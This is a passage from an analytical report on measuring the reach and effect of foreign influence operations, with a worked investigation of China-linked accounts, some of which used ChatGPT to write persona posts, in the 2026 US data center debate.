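The scale works best when the operators wrote the material. If a candidate reads out Whitt's bill because a neighbor showed it to her, the bill has reached category five, but the forty accounts had nothing to do with it. The commentator with 300,000 followers might count as a prominent person, which would put anything he says in category five before an operation does anything. For boosted speakers, it makes more sense to credit the operation only with steps someone can trace to it, as when a reporter remembers finding the bill through one of the accounts.

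Category six also mixes effect with content. An operation can qualify by leading to an official inquiry, which shows that it reached someone, or by calling for violence, even if nobody reads the call.

The scale measures private encouragement poorly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral, and fits badly when operators are trying to build relationships or join a community. Anthropic made the same point about the commercial service that used Claude to run political personas. The messages Whitt gets from the supposed mother in the next county would hardly register on the scale, even if they are the reason Whitt speaks at the hearing.

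### Six networks before the 2022 midterms

On October 26, 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six fake networks that had posted about the coming US midterm elections. Three had technical links to China and three to Iran. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues counted 705,864 tweets and found that 592,333 of them, about 84%, had no likes. They concluded that the networks had not drawn significant engagement from the public.

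That conclusion seems right overall, but the 84% is harder to interpret for accounts that mostly repost. A like on a repost goes to the original post, so a repost can show zero likes even if many people saw it. The networks reposted a lot. One of them, with 22 accounts, reposted the leadership author Lolly Daskal 12,396 times and Donald Trump Jr. 2,741 times. If the total of 705,864 includes such reposts, as it seems to, many of the zeros don't measure how many people the accounts reached or how many more people saw Trump Jr.'s posts, though someone with his following probably gained very little.

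Engagement was also uneven. A network of 16 accounts linked to Iran wrote only 3.5% of the tweets but received 1,359,772 likes, or about 55 per tweet. One of its personas, @AliciaSmith987, had 24,319 followers and got 29,120 likes for a tweet about President Zelenskyy refusing asylum. The network had joined a community of Trump's opponents who followed one another and shared one another's posts, so many of the likes probably came from people who already agreed. Some may not have come from real people, since DiResta points out that operators often have some accounts write posts and others boost them.

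10Votes81, a much less popular account also linked to Iran, ranked higher on the Breakout Scale. It posed as a progressive advocacy group and had 2,244 followers, and its most successful tweet drew 612 engagements. But NBC's Washington station quoted one of its tweets about a voting rights event. Several progressives, including Senate candidate John Fetterman, thanked it for its support, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook. That puts the account in category four, and arguably five. @AliciaSmith987 might only be in category one if its likes all came from the same community.

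The replies from candidates were mostly routine, and genuine organizations had sponsored the voting rights event, so 10Votes81 may have changed nothing. But an investigator who looked only for popular tweets would have missed its contact with candidates and the press. Popular tweets are also rare in Chinese operations, and the network that posted about data centers had almost no audience.

### Exposure to Russian accounts in 2016

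Engagement counts leave out people who read a post without interacting with it. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring exposure by combining a survey with people's Twitter feeds. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 Americans in April 2016 and again just before the presidential election, then asked afterward whether and how they had voted. The respondents also shared their Twitter account names. The researchers collected eight months of posts from the accounts those respondents followed and picked out posts from accounts that Twitter later tied to foreign operations.

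In the last month of the campaign, an average of 4 posts a day from Russian accounts appeared in a respondent's feed, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. The median respondent had none in that month. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents.

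By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures to the foreign accounts' posts came through reposts, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents had chosen to follow. Most people didn't follow the foreign accounts.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more. They looked at eight policy issues, political ideology, how far apart people thought Trump and Clinton were, and voting. They found no meaningful relationship. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarization, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For voting, they estimated that exposure was associated with 0.18 percentage points less support for Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points less to 0.78 points more (0.7 elsewhere in the paper). They compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but he won Michigan by only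 about 0.2 points. The study therefore can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a very close state, although its best estimate is near zero and slightly unfavorable to Trump.

The unequal exposure also limits what the study can show. Most of the evidence about heavy exposure comes from about 15 people, or 1% of the 1,496 in the sample, and the most exposed were largely committed Republicans already. Heavy exposure among undecided voters might have had a different effect. The researchers also couldn't tell which posts people had read, and couldn't randomly assign exposure. They studied only Twitter, and they warn that Russia may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that its campaign had worked.

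The study also counts only posts that the operated accounts wrote. If a Russian account had reposted someone like Whitt, and one of her neighbors had then shared her post, the post would have appeared in a respondent's feed as Whitt's own and the researchers would not have counted it. The null result therefore applies much better to Russia's own messages than to posts by the Americans its accounts boosted.

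Published figures for the same Russian operation vary widely because they measure different things. Twitter counted 288 million views over two and a half months, and 1.4 million likes, reposts, replies and similar interactions. Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post on Twitter in eight months. None of these figures measures the operation's effect on the election.

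### Scoring operated accounts by whom they reached

Di Marco and colleagues tried to work out how much coordinated accounts contribute to a post's spread once someone has identified them. They drew each post's reposts as a tree, in which every account hangs below the one it got the post from. The coordinated accounts' influence is the number of ordinary accounts directly below them. Dividing this by the highest total that the same number of accounts could have achieved anywhere in the tree gives a score between 0 and 1:

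score = observed influence ÷ best possible influence

Suppose Whitt posts her bill, Ben and Carla repost it from her, and Dana and Ed repost it from Ben. The table shows what happens if exactly one of the five accounts in this tree is operated. The last column uses a second measure, described below.

| Operated account | Ordinary accounts directly below | Score | Expected accounts reached in the cascade model |
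|---|---|---|---|
| Whitt | Ben and Carla | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 1 + (2 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.3²) = 1.78 |
| Ben | Dana and Ed | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 1 + (2 × 0.3) = 1.6 |
| Carla, Dana or Ed | None | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 | 1 |

If the operation runs both Ben and Carla, their influence is still 2, but the best possible influence for two accounts is 3. An operation would reach 3 by controlling Whitt and Ben, who have Carla, Dana and Ed directly below them. Ben and Carla therefore score 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. But Whitt is a real person whom the operation boosts, so it can't take her position. If the calculation allows only positions below Whitt, the best possible influence is 2, and Ben and Carla score 1. The published measure can therefore make an operation that boosts sincere speakers look less effective than it was.

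A tree of thousands of accounts has too many possible combinations of ordinary and coordinated accounts to check them all. Di Marco and colleagues start with the last accounts to repost and work up to the original post, combining branches as they go. For each account, they store the best total for every possible number of coordinated accounts in its branch, once assuming the account itself is ordinary and once assuming it is coordinated.

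They applied this to tweets about the 2019 UK general election. Of 49,331 trees, they scored the 4,116 that had at least 15 accounts, at least one coordinated account, and no connected part too large to compute. Twitter's data link every repost directly to the original author, so earlier researchers had guessed each repost's path from who followed whom. In the larger trees, the coordinated accounts often had only about 10% of the maximum possible influence. High scores came mainly from small trees with few coordinated accounts.

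"Coordinated" in these data means only that accounts behaved alike. The most tightly coordinated groups in the same election were domestic activists, including women campaigning about their pensions, so the low scores are weak evidence about how foreign operations perform.

The score also leaves out later reposts and what people would have shared anyway. If 500 people repost Whitt's bill from Dana, Ben still gets credit only for Dana and Ed. And if Dana follows Whitt as well as Ben, she might have shared the bill without him. The best possible placement is a useful standard of comparison, but it can't replace an estimate of what would have happened without the operation.

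### Why some state campaigns look influential

The results were very different for the state campaigns in Seckin and colleagues' collection. Di Marco and colleagues didn't have trees for these, so they built a network for each campaign with links from authors to the accounts that had reposted them. They then used the independent cascade model to simulate how a message might spread. The operated accounts start with the message. Each account that has it gets one chance to pass it along each of its links, with a 30% probability of success, and the simulation ends when no new accounts receive it.

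In the five-account example, Ben passes the message to Dana and Ed with probability 0.3 each, so the expected number of accounts reached, including Ben, is 1.6. Whitt's expected number is higher because a message from her can also reach Dana and Ed through Ben.

The researchers ran the simulation 20 times for each campaign and compared the results with simulations that started from the same number of randomly chosen accounts, or from accounts in the best-connected core of the network. Operated accounts did better than the core accounts in most of the Iranian campaigns and in Ecuador's. Cuba's showed a similar pattern, while the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally had lower ratios. The number of operated accounts did not explain the differences.

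The researchers checked whether the method caused the contrast with the UK by extracting trees from the state campaigns' networks and scoring them in the first way. Most of the operated accounts scored highly there too, except in some very small trees, so the data is a likelier explanation than the method. The researchers suggest that the UK accounts may have been ineffective, or that the procedure for finding them was flawed.

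Some of the modeled influence also comes from counting the operated accounts themselves among those the message reached. They made up 37% of the accounts in the network from the United Arab Emirates, so the message had reached 37% of that network before the simulation began. This matters less for Ecuador and Cuba, where the shares were 5% and 4%.

A more basic problem is that the model can't measure the influence of accounts that only repost. Its links run from a post's original author to the accounts that share it, so an account that has never written a post has no links through which to spread a message. If all forty accounts did nothing but repost Whitt, the model would show them reaching nobody except themselves. Most posts in the Ecuadorian and Cuban campaigns were reposts, but the campaigns' influence in the model presumably comes from the minority of posts that the operated accounts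 wrote.

Di Marco and colleagues say they estimated "structural diffusion potential," or how far a message could travel given who is connected to whom. The 30% probability is an assumption, but the three groups of accounts compared similarly at values from 10% to 90%. The model ignores timing, ranking algorithms, the content of posts and differences between people. It also can't distinguish someone persuaded by Whitt's bill from someone who shared it because their own bill had gone up. More contact might not have persuaded anyone either. A chatbot that argued covertly with voters for eight weeks barely changed their views.

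### What engagement counts miss

Forty early likes might lead X to recommend Whitt's post to thousands of strangers who read it and don't react. Public counts would show only the forty likes. To detect this, an investigator would need X's record of how each viewer reached the post, whether through Whitt's own account, a repost, a search or a recommendation. X would also have to calculate how it would have ranked the post without those likes. Schlessinger and colleagues faced the same obstacle with trending topics, because only the platforms know what each user saw.

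Press coverage is easier to trace. The investigator can ask the reporter where they found Whitt and whether the number of shares affected the decision to run the story. An editor might ignore one woman's electricity bill but assign a reporter to a bill that appears to have upset hundreds of people. In that case the operation influenced the coverage even if the story never mentions an operated account. Emails and search histories from before publication would be better evidence than the reporter's memory.

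Amplification might also encourage Whitt to keep going. Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman (2009), in *Feedback loops of attention in peer production*, found that people who stopped getting attention on YouTube and the link-sharing site Digg tended to stop contributing. That doesn't prove that attention keeps people going, since people who are losing interest may also make worse posts, which get less attention. In an experiment reported in *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019), members who usually received little feedback became 0.3% more likely to post when LinkedIn gave them more attention, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

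Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested the effect of praise from strangers. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced Reddit users in forums on nonpolitical subjects. Most of these users, chosen at random, received a $1 award from an account that looked either human or openly automated. A message with the award praised their logic, empathy or integrity, or told them they had won a lottery. Over the next 12 hours, none of the awards made people post more than a comparison group that received nothing, and lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them post less.

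But many recipients wrote back privately to thank the giver. They replied more often to the apparently human account than to the bot, and more often when it praised their reasoning or integrity than when they had won a lottery. A stranger who wants to influence Whitt may care more about a private reply than about how often she posts, since the reply starts a conversation in which the stranger can suggest a hearing to attend. One award for a comment in an advice forum is much weaker encouragement than weeks of support for someone with a grievance.

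An investigator could look for this effect by comparing how often Whitt posted about the utility before and after the forty accounts appeared, and by comparing her with neighbors whose bills rose by the same amount. Her private messages would show who suggested going to the hearing, and when. Whitt can also say whether she had already planned to go, though after weeks of encouragement she may not be sure.

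## A worked investigation of Chinese-linked accounts in the US data center debate

Carol Whitt blames her utility for her electricity bill, but many real Americans blame AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In June and August 2026, OpenAI and X reported that Chinese-linked accounts had joined in the complaint. The case suits the procedure well because the accounts shared real local news and an outside researcher checked one of the disclosures.

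### How many Americans already objected

An investigator has to know how common an opinion was before deciding what foreign accounts added to it. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, compares two polls by Heatmap, a climate news outlet. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, gives figures from the University of Pennsylvania and YouGov and, despite the headline, calls the organic opposition "very real."

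| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Heatmap | A data center near you | Evenly split |
| February and March 2026 | University of Pennsylvania | New data centers in your area | 49% opposed |
| May 2026 | Heatmap | A data center near you | 21% in favor, 71% opposed |
| Early August 2026 | University of Pennsylvania | New data centers in your area | 61% opposed |
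| Late August 2026 | YouGov | New data centers' effect on the country | 24% good, 47% bad |

Both pollsters that asked twice found that opposition rose. Opposition was 71% in a May poll and 61% in an August poll, but these came from different pollsters, who may have worded their questions differently, so the gap may not reflect a decline. YouGov found that 60% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 33% of Republicans thought new data centers were bad for the country, so the opinion exists in every political group, though unevenly.

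People also protested in person. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, protests had reached 42 states by July, and the number of construction moratoriums had passed 500 by August. Deseret News (2026) reported that anger about a huge project in Box Elder County, Utah, helped bring down the president of the state Senate in June. The newspaper's poll found that 26% of Utah voters favored the project and 60% opposed it.

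On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Foreign accounts could still have helped form these opinions. But most Americans surveyed in the Pennsylvania poll complained about data centers, so such complaints are almost useless for identifying who runs an account.

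### OpenAI's data center cluster

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It named one of them "Data Center Bandwagon." The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds.

Their best documented subject was a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. Customers cover the cost through their bills. The users asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's story about auction prices. They also asked for short comments that blamed data centers and AI for the higher prices and said ordinary households would pay. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the comments and pictures alongside links to real news stories. One of their hashtags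 was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centers.

The four questions from Whitt's case have mixed answers here. The journalists who wrote the linked stories are real, and OpenAI did not dispute their reporting. The people who appeared to share the stories were invented, and the accounts hid who was paying. Unlike the forty accounts that only repost Whitt, these accounts also posted their own comments. The operation was therefore partly amplification and partly ordinary impersonation. OpenAI could detect it because of the impersonation, since operators who only shared links would have had little reason to use ChatGPT.

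OpenAI made a more specific attribution than most. It judged that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. One of the documents they uploaded described the team's objectives and how it set up accounts to evade detection. OpenAI has not named the company or published the document, so outsiders cannot verify these claims.

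Even if OpenAI is right about the employer, it has not shown that a government ordered the data center posts. A company with provincial clients may also have commercial clients, or may choose some subjects itself. The same users asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and to write comments aimed at his team's account. A private company has no obvious commercial reason to harass a dissident, so these requests are better evidence of a government client than anything in the posts about electricity.

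The operators may have wanted to slow down data centers, or they may have been giving new accounts topical content before using them for a client. One of the team's work reports, about Facebook, recommended building trustworthy personas with lifestyle and current affairs content, keeping backup accounts, and combining ordinary engagement with paid ads. Sharing news about American power prices makes an account look like an American's. OpenAI's published evidence fits both explanations.

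Users in the cluster also had ChatGPT write private messages encouraging a YouTuber, but these were about a former Chinese police officer, not data centers. Their invented personas included Chinese students, mothers, clerks and investors living in America. OpenAI could see the users' requests, but its report doesn't say whether they sent the messages or whether the YouTuber replied. An investigator could find out by asking the YouTuber, who could also check their inbox for anyone suggesting data centers as a topic.

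### The second cluster and the Category One rating

OpenAI called the other cluster "Tech and Tariffs." Its users asked for short comments and cartoons that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Some of their other prompts used terms typical of China's police system, but OpenAI couldn't identify the users' employer.

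OpenAI also connected this cluster to a set of X accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT had exposed their data. Some of those accounts reposted a Tech and Tariffs post. Another time, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated verified user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post, and all of them looked fake. They dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

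That check makes the evidence much stronger. If hundreds of ordinary people had quoted the post as well, two fake accounts could easily have found it independently. When everyone who quotes a stranger's post appears to be fake, coincidence is a poor explanation. The stranger would still appear in the middle of any map of the operation, despite having no connection to it.

The shared post connects the tariff accounts to the accounts complaining about ChatGPT, but it doesn't connect either group to the data center accounts. OpenAI described both clusters in one report, and both sets of users wrote in Simplified Chinese, used VPNs and had ChatGPT edit their work reports. Two unrelated Chinese contractors could also have these similarities.

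Readers can make the same mistake about the operation's reach. OpenAI's rating of category one, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, appears in the report's section on Tech and Tariffs and in OpenAI's separate case study of that cluster. *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), OpenAI's case study of the other cluster, gives no rating and does not discuss impact.

The data center cluster might belong in category two rather than category one. OpenAI wrote that its users' posts appeared on "multiple social media platforms," although the examples it described in detail were on X. Material that appears on several platforms is in category two even if hardly anyone reads it.

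OpenAI found no evidence that the data center cluster had achieved "meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity, and concluded that neither cluster had gained much genuine engagement. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters, "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded," according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. An investigator can cite these statements for the data center accounts, but should cite the category only for the tariff accounts.

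### X's 200 accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Two hundred of them posted about American AI and energy policy. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes the announcement at length. It describes posts that blamed data centers for higher household electricity prices and strain on the grid, and AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. X called the debate legitimate and did not say that any of the claims were false.

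X published much less than OpenAI had. It named no accounts, operators or employer, and gave no technical evidence for calling the accounts Chinese and no figures for views or engagement. Walker noted that X had not made clear what it would do about the accounts. X has the login records, so it could have supplied the evidence that outsiders lack. Without that evidence, readers can suspect a link to China but can't tell who ran the accounts or who employed them.

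DiResta asked whether the 200 accounts belonged to a dedicated campaign against data centers or to a much larger spam operation that had data centers as one theme. The 200 accounts make up 0.1% of the farm. To judge whether that share is high, a reader would need to know what share of ordinary American accounts were posting about data centers at the same time. If it was also about 0.1%, the farm's accounts, taken together, were no more likely than ordinary ones to post about data centers.

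Some people repeated the larger number instead. Former congressman Chris Stewart told Deseret News, "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." He may have meant that X had missed some accounts, but X had said nothing to support his estimate. In the same interview, Stewart said that some residents' concerns were real and that developers shouldn't tell communities China had duped them.

X and OpenAI both had a commercial interest in the subject, because OpenAI and the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, need data centers. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in the construction. His caution is reasonable, but OpenAI's finding that the operation failed is more credible than a finding of success would have been,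 because OpenAI would have gained from showing that China had stirred up the opposition.

### Ninety posts in January

Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had investigated the supposed Scots, found a way to check X's announcement. TNW describes his method, based on Business Insider's report. X had included screenshots of a few posts, and one showed the hashtag #capacityauction. Linvill searched for that hashtag in a Clemson tool that keeps data from accounts X has suspended.

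He found 90 posts, all from January 2026. Several linked to local coverage of an auction by PJM, the grid operator for Ohio, Maryland and several other states. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and called the episode a "non-story."

An obscure hashtag was probably the best tool available to him. Pacheco and colleagues' method for mapping reposts excludes accounts with fewer than ten reposts, so it would have missed accounts that posted only two or three times. A detector that looks for changes in an account's habits would have had no earlier activity to compare. But a real energy analyst might also use #capacityauction, and X suspends accounts for many reasons. A careful investigator would read the 90 posts to check that no analyst wrote any of them.

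Linvill also recognized some of the posts in X's screenshots as ones from OpenAI's June report, and he considered the two disclosures "very, very clearly connected." X's announcement is therefore partly a second report of the same operation. It corroborates OpenAI's finding that fake accounts existed, but it doesn't show that another group of Chinese operators had taken up the issue. The overlap also doesn't show who ran the other 199,800 accounts, because only some of the 200 data center accounts are known to have posted material from OpenAI's report.

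Linvill told Business Insider, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers." That is a little stronger than his evidence, because posts with zero engagement may still have been read. But these were new accounts that X suspended after two or three posts, so they probably had few readers. A bigger gap is that the 59 accounts make up only about 30% of the 200 that X reported, and the search covered only one hashtag. OpenAI had listed two others, #datacenters and #datacentersuccess, and some accounts may have used none. X could settle the question by publishing the view counts for all 200.

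Between the University of Pennsylvania's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 percentage points, or about 32 million American adults. The 90 posts all appeared before the earlier survey began in February, so they are unlikely to have caused the increase unless someone influential picked them up, and no researcher has found anyone who did. The dates don't rule out an effect from accounts that nobody has found.

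An investigator can also ask whether the posts affected policy. In August 2026, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze much of the state's data center construction. When Fox News asked him about China, he accepted that the country was trying to influence the debate, but said he had acted after "listening to and working with constituents." A politician would probably say that whether or not the posts had influenced him. But Abbott also cited requests for five times as much power as Texas could supply, a problem that state officials could measure independently of the posts on X.

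### The local news site in the screenshots

One of the posts displayed by X linked to an article in the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a small news website. The site is the closest equivalent to Carol Whitt in this case. Its publisher, David Higgins II, told the Washington Free Beacon that it had "no relationship with those accounts and no knowledge of who operates them," and that it had neither paid for nor approved any promotion.

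Higgins would have denied a connection even if one existed, so his denial isn't conclusive. But nobody has offered evidence against it, and anyone can post a link to a public article without telling the publisher. The Chronicle belongs in the top row of the table of what speakers know, with people whom an operation boosts without contacting them.

The Chronicle may have better evidence of the operation's reach than any outside researcher, because websites usually record which pages their visitors come from. If only three people came to the article from X in January, the operation brought it almost no readers, but 3,000 visits would be a reason to reexamine Linvill's conclusion.

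The operators may have done more than share local news. In an August update to its report, Alethea says that Chinese users of ChatGPT made a comic strip look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. Alethea doesn't name the outlet. Such a false label would be impersonation, because it attributes the operators' words to a real newsroom. An investigator should record it separately from a plain link, which leaves the journalists' words unchanged.

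X's announcement drew 3.2 million views, according to TNW. Its screenshots probably exposed the Chronicle's article and the operators' cartoons to a far larger audience than before.

### What Graphika saw

Graphika, which blamed most brand backlashes on influential real people rather than bots, had been following the data center debate on several platforms for about a year. In June 2026 its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED, for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, that the firm had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions.

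One exception was a network on several platforms that used AI-generated avatars to comment on many social issues but mentioned American technology companies only "sporadically." The other was a group of Facebook pages that posted AI-generated pictures attacking data centers. Many of their administrators were in Bangladesh, and Sadek thought the pages might exist only to make money. She said Americans were leading the online conversation.

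Sadek's statement is good evidence that no large foreign campaign was visible to a firm looking for one, but weaker evidence about small ones. The platforms WIRED listed as examples were Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok, while the accounts in OpenAI's report were mainly on X. Most of the accounts Linvill found lasted only a few posts. In June, Linvill told NPR, "We haven't found much." He found the 90 posts two months later, but only because X had published a screenshot with a searchable hashtag.

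Graphika's *The #Americans* describes three sets of activity that autumn, connected with the long-running Chinese network Spamouflage, in which accounts posed as US voters before the midterm elections. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, lists their subjects as election integrity, American democracy, immigration and the previous year's government shutdown. Data centers are not on the list. Four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity had turned to amplifying pro-Trump personas.

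The most popular account presented itself as a Philippine culture blog and had more than 200,000 followers. Graphika couldn't tell whether operators had hijacked it or its owner had sold it. Either way, many of those followers had presumably come for Philippine culture, so the follower count is a poor measure of how many Americans its political posts reached.

### The rare earths campaign of 2022

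China-linked accounts had opposed American industrial projects before. In 2022, Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates the market. The network then targeted Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth, an American one, after announcements about new North American production. The security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, both concluded that the aim was to damage China's competitors.

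The campaign resembled the data center posts in its disguise as well as its targets. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a tough policy toward China, some accounts posed as Texans to encourage opposition to rare earths processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma. An operator willing to do this might also invent Marylanders worried about a data center.

OpenAI compared the rare earths campaign with the accounts that falsely accused ChatGPT of leaking data, because both attacked particular companies. It also noted that the Chinese government's economic plan published in 2021 made advanced rare earth materials a priority, and that Communist Party recommendations adopted in October 2025 did the same for AI. The accounts attacking ChatGPT began posting later that year.

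The precedent makes it more plausible that a Chinese operator would take up data centers as a topic, but it isn't evidence about who did so in January 2026. The rare earths accounts belonged to Spamouflage, while OpenAI attributed the data center posts to a company's social media team and did not connect them with that network. The timing is suggestive at best, because Chinese plans name many priorities and American technology companies are in the news every week.

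### Alethea's three layers

Alethea's July 2026 report covers Russia and Iran as well as China. It describes three layers (state media, covert operations and content farms), which an investigator should assess separately because they involve very different people.

The state media stories were mostly open propaganda or ordinary news with a slant. Alethea cites a segment on the Russian broadcaster RT about towns resisting data centers and a headline in China Daily about soaring American electricity bills. RT's social media accounts also openly amplified a real American voice by sharing clips of the commentator Tucker Carlson warning about data centers.

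Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day. Its updated report describes them as part of a push against data centers, but elsewhere on the same page it calls them only "mentions of data centers," which could include neutral or favorable ones. The number is also hard to interpret without comparisons, such as how often the same outlets mentioned American inflation or crime, and how often the British or German press mentioned data centers.

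Much of the Chinese coverage was for Chinese readers. About 46 articles in state media contrasted China's successful construction with American failure, and popular Chinese news portals made a similar comparison for domestic audiences. These articles may reveal a lot about how Beijing wants its own citizens to see the United States, but they are unlikely to have influenced many voters in Maryland.

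The most clearly covert operation in the report concerned a facility under construction in Hrazdan, Armenia, not an American data center. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, invented two stories about the facility. One, on a website imitating TechCrunch, warned of a magnitude 7.4 earthquake within 35 days, and a spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps amplified the story. The other appeared on an imitation of Gizmodo under a real journalist's name. Because both stories were fabricated, an investigator could start by checking the facts, as officials did with the Louisiana chemical plant.

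Two other Russian channels did address the American debate. Portal Kombat, a network of hundreds of websites, claimed that data centers were stealing water and electricity from rural communities. Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, described data centers as a burden on ordinary Americans. It also dismissed OpenAI's report and called the opposition "organic." Alethea thinks Rybar was trying to discredit findings of foreign interference in advance. Alethea may be right, but Rybar's description of the opposition was still largely correct, and OpenAI had said much the same.

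The content farms included Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana," whose anonymous operators in Bangladesh deceived readers about where they lived. Alethea offers no evidence that a state employed them, and Graphika offers a simpler explanation, that they wanted advertising money. A page that earns money from outrage would attack data centers whenever its readers were angry about them and switch to another topic when they lost interest.

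Alethea's language about consequences goes well beyond its evidence. It calls data centers "the first industry where the playbook has fully played out" and warns of stalled permits and radicalized opposition. But when Grayson Richards asked about effects, the company replied, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact." In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) credits Alethea with keeping its individual claims narrower than the story they tell together. Alethea also sells protection against such campaigns, and its report ends by inviting companies to contact it.

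Richards found no factual errors in the report, but objected that it grouped a few fabrications with a large amount of accurate material. Pro-Russian accounts had shared thermal images of data centers that PBS had filmed and broadcast. Chinese outlets had reported concerns about household bills that Reuters, Brookings and *The New York Times* had already covered. He concluded that nearly every example was American work that had been translated, reposted or rewritten, often for people outside the United States. Alethea did not dispute this, and said foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods because they don't need to.

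Both of them have a point, but the accuracy of the material doesn't settle the question. Forty fake neighbors sharing Whitt's bill would mislead people even though the bill is accurate. The more useful test is whether the audience can tell who is speaking. RT and China Daily pass it, whatever one thinks of their coverage. The accounts that shared the PBS footage might fail it if their owners were hiding a connection to the Russian government. The label "pro-Kremlin" doesn't establish such a connection, because it describes an opinion and could apply to a volunteer like the engineer in Indiana.

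With the state media, the Armenian stories and the Bangladeshi pages set aside, Alethea's evidence of covert state activity against American data centers consists mainly of Rybar, Portal Kombat and the comic strip from OpenAI's case. Alethea's system also rates activity as "coordinated," but the report gives no false positive rate and doesn't compare the flagged accounts with those of ordinary people who were angry about the same projects.

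### The findings side by side

The table shows how far each attribution has gone. X's 200 accounts overlap with OpenAI's data center cluster, so adding their rows together would count some activity twice.

| Activity | What investigators have established | Furthest link of attribution | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon accounts | Fake Americans posted comments and cartoons, with links to real local news | Probable employer: a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Who ordered the posts is unknown | No meaningful breakout found, and no category assigned |
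| Tech and Tariffs accounts | Fake accounts attacked US technology policy, and connected ones attacked OpenAI | Probable country: China. Employer unknown | Category one, with little or no engagement |
| X's 200 accounts | Some shared material from the Data Center Bandwagon cluster | Suspected country: China. X published no evidence | No engagement for at least 59 accounts, nothing published for the rest |
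| The other 199,800 accounts in X's bot farm | Only X's statement that they exist | Suspected country: China. X published no evidence | Nothing published |
| Network with AI-generated avatars | Accounts on several platforms sometimes mentioned US technology companies | A foreign actor that Graphika did not name | Nothing published |
| Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media | Outlets openly covered and criticized US data centers | State ownership is public | About 700 mentions, audience unmeasured |
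| Rybar and Portal Kombat | Both criticized US data centers | Country: Russia. State direction of these posts not shown | Unmeasured |
| Storm-1516 | It invented stories about a data center in Armenia | Country: Russia. State direction of these stories not shown | One Iranian military spokesperson amplified a story, audience unmeasured |
| Facebook pages with American local names | Anonymous operators posted AI-generated pictures | Country: Bangladesh. Probably run for profit | Unmeasured |

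## Testing claims that critics of AI are foreign-backed

Investigators found foreign accounts posting about data centers, but none reported that the people running them had paid or instructed an American group. During 2026, several politicians and one prominent investor made the much bigger claim that foreign governments or foreign money were behind the groups themselves, where "behind" can mean at least four things.

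| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is public about opposition to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state agrees with the group | Statements by both | Plenty, in Chinese and Russian state media |
| It boosts the group | Open coverage, or covert accounts traced to an operator | Open coverage of local campaigns, and fake accounts that shared local news with almost no audience |
| It funds the group | Payments traced back to the state | Payments from private foreign donors and from an American in Shanghai, but none traced to a government |
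| It directs the group | Requests, and signs that the group followed them | None |

Agreement between a critic and a foreign state is common and means little. Carol Whitt and China Daily, for example, both say American electricity bills are too high. The other three claims are more serious, but people often use evidence for one of them to support another.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

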